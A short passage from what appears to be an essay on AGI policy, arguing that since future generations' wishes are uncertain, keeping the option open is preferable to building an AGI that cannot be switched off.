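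Such members would still be guessing what future people would want. One might say that her great-grandchildren would never forgive people for risking their existence, while another might say the same about withholding a cure for ageing. They might agree more easily on keeping the choice open. Later generations could still build AGI if this one declined to, as long as the ban could be repealed, but they couldn't undo a decision to build an AGI that can't be switched off.
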